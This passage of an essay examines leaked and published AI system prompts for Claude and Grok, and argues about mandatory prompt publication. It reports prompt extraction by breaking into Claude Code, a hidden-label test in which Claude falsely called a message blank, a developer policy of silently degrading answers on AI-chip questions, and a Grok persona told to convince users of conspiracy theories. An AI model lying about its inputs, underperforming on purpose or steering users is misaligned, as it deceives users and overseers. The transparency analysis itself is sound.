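The rule about politicians is on the November page but in neither the July leak nor the official July text, so its absence from the leak is only a difference between versions. Someone who compared the leak with just the November page might suspect the leaker of cutting the rule. If the leak lacked the ban on malicious code, it would be more likely that the model had skipped a passage or that the leak came from a chat using one of the unpublished versions.

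Many passages that appear only in the leak are probably tool instructions, since the official prompt mentions web search, file creation, memory and other features that users can switch on. The official prompt also names six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may add during a conversation, including a "cyber_warning" and an "ethics_reminder", but doesn't give their wording. A leak of one of these messages would reveal its wording, but Anthropic has already disclosed that it exists.

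Instructions for using a tool can also steer a model's answers, so they are worth reading. Grok's order to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was among its instructions for handling search results. The prompt that Anthropic publishes is for chats with web search turned off, so a similar instruction for Claude would be in the unpublished part. Nobody has produced evidence of one, but the search instructions in the Opus 5 leak are a better place to check for steering than those for displaying a map.

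Willison found a gap of this kind in September. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5 told the model to give abusive users one warning before using a tool to end the conversation. The Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned the tool, so a reader of the official page might have concluded that Claude had stopped ending conversations. When Willison asked, Claude described detailed rules for using the tool and said they came from a separate block after the core prompt.

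The details are Claude's own account and may be inaccurate, but they fit Anthropic's statement that it uses prompt versions it doesn't publish, and an earlier official prompt had named the tool Claude described. Anthropic had probably moved the rule to an unpublished part of the prompt. The rule is a tool instruction that also governs how Claude treats users.

### The 953,659 characters of Fable 5.2

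A much larger leak in November 2026 shows that comparing lengths can be misleading. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Pliny published the instructions for Claude Fable 5.2 just over two hours after its release. The file had 953,659 characters, about 30 times the 31,881 in Anthropic's official prompt.

| Part of the leaked file | Approximate characters |
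|---|---|
| 44 guides to particular tasks, such as booking a restaurant by phone | 428,000 |
| Descriptions of 128 tools | 330,000 |
| Behaviour, memory and safety | 196,000 |

But the article says that Pliny obtained the file by breaking into Claude Code, and the official text is for ordinary chat. Anthropic doesn't publish prompts for Claude Code, so the comparison doesn't show that the company left 97% of its chat prompt out of the archive. The file's 196,000 characters on behaviour, memory and safety deserve more attention than its total length, because they exclude the tools and task guides and are still about six times as long as the official chat prompt.

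The article's most serious claim concerns line 119. According to 凤凰网, the line discloses that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's ability to optimise low-level code for AI chips, and contains instructions for Claude to doubt its own judgement on such tasks and consult outside documents. The article treats this as a hidden attempt to stop customers using Claude to speed up the training of other models.

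The article doesn't report checking the official Fable 5.2 prompt for the line, which is necessary before calling it undisclosed. Other details in the same part of the article, such as Fable and Mythos sharing one underlying model, appear on Anthropic's public page for Opus 5, so a line's presence in a leaked file doesn't show that it was secret. If Anthropic did weaken the model at this task, telling it to be less confident would help users who asked for that kind of code.

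The general subject was already public too. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Fable would silently give worse answers to some questions about designing AI chips, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model giving worse answers to slow down research that conflicts with its maker's goals, and later added that Anthropic had backed down after researchers protested. Anthropic would have to clarify whether line 119 describes a remnant of that policy or a separate decision.

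Asking the model is a poor way to settle such questions. 凤凰网 describes a hidden label that the web app adds to every message to set how hard Claude should think. Pliny put a remark about liking turtles inside this label, and Claude twice replied, falsely, that the message was blank. When he asked it to guess his favourite animal, it said the turtle. Claude may have been trying to follow a rule, since the published Opus 5 prompt tells it to treat text in such labels with caution.

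### Gaps in xAI's repository

At its best, xAI's repository let outsiders follow a correction line by line. In July 2025, when xAI stopped Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions, it published the edit the same day. In a second edit, to a separate file, xAI told Grok not to trust websites about its own identity, and it later added "even when asked" to that instruction.

The files are templates, so a published line may not reach every user. In the Grok 3 prompt that AI Futures quotes, the line about searching the web appears only if search is on, and the instructions about memory appear only if memory is on. If those instructions were missing from a prompt extracted with memory off, that would not be a discrepancy.

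The most serious known gap emerged that same July. The repository's history did not include the sentence about not fearing to offend the politically correct, which xAI partly blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. If a separate code update had restored the sentence, as xAI said, the repository could have recorded the main prompt files accurately and still missed part of what Grok received. The old instructions may also have predated the repository, which was only two months old.

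Readers found this gap by comparing the archive with xAI's apology, which quoted the missing sentence, rather than through an extraction. If xAI had blamed the update without quoting the instructions, nobody outside the company could have known that the published record was incomplete.

The case of Grok 4 Heavy is less clear. Users had trouble getting it to print its prompt that same week. The Future of Life Institute's list of the repository's contents in November 2025 has no separate entry for Heavy, though Heavy may have shared the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. A user got Heavy to print part of a prompt, which introduced Grok as "a curious AI". The first prompt xAI published opened by naming Grok 3 and did not use that phrase.

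That difference might mean Heavy had an unpublished prompt. But as Willison noted, Heavy may have found another Grok prompt through web search, and it could also have made up the opening. The missing entry is a good reason to ask xAI what prompt Heavy received, but it doesn't show that xAI was hiding anything.

404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that xAI's own website exposed the prompts for Grok's characters. They covered a romantic anime companion, a doctor, a therapist, and a character instructed to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as that a secret global cabal controls the world. The Institute's later list of the repository's contents does not include these characters.

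The conspiracy theorist shows why the product's context matters. If a user has knowingly chosen such a character, the instruction is part of the entertainment. The same words in the prompt for ordinary Grok would be serious steering. They are troubling even in a character's prompt, because they instruct the model to persuade the user, not just to play a believer.

After the July incidents, Willison recommended that xAI update its repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would prevent delays and forgotten edits, but only for the files the system copies. To catch instructions that another part of the software adds, xAI would have to record the complete text just before it reaches the model, remove users' messages, and publish the rest.

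### The case for mandatory publication

AI Futures wants governments to consider requiring companies to publish their system prompts and their model specifications, which describe the behaviour they train their models to have. Its argument about prompts has six main premises.

1. More and more people get information from chatbots, and perhaps opinions too.
2. A company can use a chatbot to steer people more subtly than it could with a search engine.
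3. The system prompt is the easiest place to do this quickly.
4. If the prompt is public, people will notice the steering and object.
5. Publication is practical, because some companies already do it.
6. A law in any large market would make companies publish for everyone.

The essay supports the second premise by comparing chatbots with search engines. A search engine can leave out an idea, but a chatbot can also argue the user out of it. The essay's hypothetical example is ChatGPT recommending a branded antidepressant to a sad user, although the group doesn't expect OpenAI to try anything so blatant. In the longer term, the group worries about far more capable systems, because people would want to know whether a system's specification required it to follow the law or to obey the company's chief executive in all circumstances.

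The Grok cases support the third premise but only partly support the fourth. In February 2025, publicity led xAI to remove an instruction within about a day. But in July xAI added to its public repository an instruction to assume that media views were biased. Publication let users and reporters find the instruction and test its effects, but it did not deter xAI from writing it.

The essay has little on why voluntary publication isn't enough, but xAI's record is one reason. The company praised openness for three months before it published anything, and later deployed instructions that were missing from its archive. Because publication was voluntary, neither the delay nor the omission broke any rule about publishing prompts.

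The sixth premise is the weakest. Anyone in the world could read a published prompt, but a company can give users in different countries different prompts. If a law covered only the version for its own market, people elsewhere could end up reading a prompt that doesn't apply to them. Publishing a prompt worldwide makes sense only if the company also states which users receive it.

#### Could a company publish a false prompt?

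A dishonest company could publish one prompt and give its model another. AI Futures argues that businesses also have reasons to lie about car emissions, calories and bank deposits, yet most are honest about most things because regulators, investors and customers punish lies more harshly than silence. It also calls for legal protection for staff who report a secret prompt.

The answer works better for outright lies than for omissions. Someone at xAI could have left out the missing sentence without lying, simply by forgetting that a second piece of software was adding text. A law would therefore have to define what a company must publish, including tool instructions and notes added during a conversation. Even then, outsiders would need leaks to check compliance. Extraction would also become more useful, because people could quickly verify extracted text that matched the published prompt and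 raise any unexplained line with the regulator.

#### Dangerous details

A prompt might list dangerous techniques that the model should withhold. AI Futures would let a company redact such a list if it explained why and had independent experts confirm that the passage contained nothing else of concern. In the essay's example, a fictional scientists' group approves the redaction of a list of secret bomb-making methods.

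Companies can often avoid the problem by writing the rule in general terms. The public Opus 5 prompt forbids Claude from explaining slang used to trade child abuse material, but doesn't list the words. Where a list is necessary, the outside review matters as much as the redaction, because a company that could black out text on its own authority could also hide steering.

#### Training as another route

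If companies publish their prompts, they might simply steer their models through training instead. AI Futures therefore also asks for model specifications, because it considers publishing or examining the whole training process impractical. Anthropic has published such a document, Claude's constitution, which is the training document behind Weiss's leak, and has given up almost all copyright in it. Willison notes that the constitution is more than ten times as long as the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

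A specification describes what a company intends, but it may omit some decisions, and the trained model may behave differently. Anthropic's plan to make Fable silently worse at certain questions became controversial because the company announced it. Reading the prompt alone might not have revealed the plan, and a disclosure rule limited to prompts would not have given users a right to the announcement.

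Prompts still matter in models with extensive safety training. In its evaluation report for Opus 5, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the chat prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a prompt, in both single questions and longer conversations. A developer that can measure such effects could publish the results with the prompt, and readers would learn much more than they would from the wording alone.

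#### Trade secrets

Compulsory publication would end a company's trade-secret claim to the published text, an objection that AI Futures' essay doesn't discuss. The objection is reasonable from a small firm whose main product is a carefully written set of instructions for someone else's model, but less convincing from a large developer. Anthropic publishes its chat prompts and still competes, and xAI licensed its prompts for reuse.

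A law could exempt tool instructions, which are usually the part rivals most want to copy, but the exemption would be safer if it depended on what each instruction does. A company could withhold the technical steps for calling a database, subject to outside review, but would have to publish any instruction about which people, sources or complaints the chatbot may mention. A blanket exemption would have covered Grok's February 2025 instruction, because that instruction was part of the search prompt.

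### Who sees the prompt under current rules

Two existing rules provide for some disclosure of system prompts, but only to officials. The first is in the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Measure 7.1, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires signatories to describe in a model report how they intend the model to behave, including its principles, how it ranks instructions and which topics it should refuse. The report must also include the system prompt. The second is memorandum M-26-04 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which concerns federal agencies that buy AI systems.

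| Arrangement | Who sees the prompt | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's archive | Anyone | When the company publishes a new version |
| EU Measure 7.1 | The regulator | When it receives the model report |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Federal agencies | In some purchases |
| AI Futures' proposal | Anyone | The essay sets no timetable |

Neither official rule makes the text public, although most of the 109 users in Neumann and colleagues' survey wanted to see at least part of a chatbot's prompt. But if a regulator has already received a company's prompt when a leak appears, it can compare the two without relying on the company's press office.

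A prompt included in a model report can soon be out of date. Opus 5's official prompt changed twice in less than four months, and a copy filed in July would have contained none of the later rules about politicians and voting. Measure 7.1 refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one, but Anthropic, for example, uses several versions for the same model. A regulator would need to ask which products and settings the filed text covers, and to get a new copy when the prompt changes.

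The European measure applies to companies that develop models, so it would not cover a furniture shop that builds a help chatbot on another company's model. The American memorandum gives agencies information as customers, and the prompt for a government product may differ from the public one. A citizen who suspects that the system prompt is steering an ordinary chatbot's answers cannot use either rule to obtain it. Unless the developer publishes the prompt, the citizen still has to extract it or wait for someone else to leak it.
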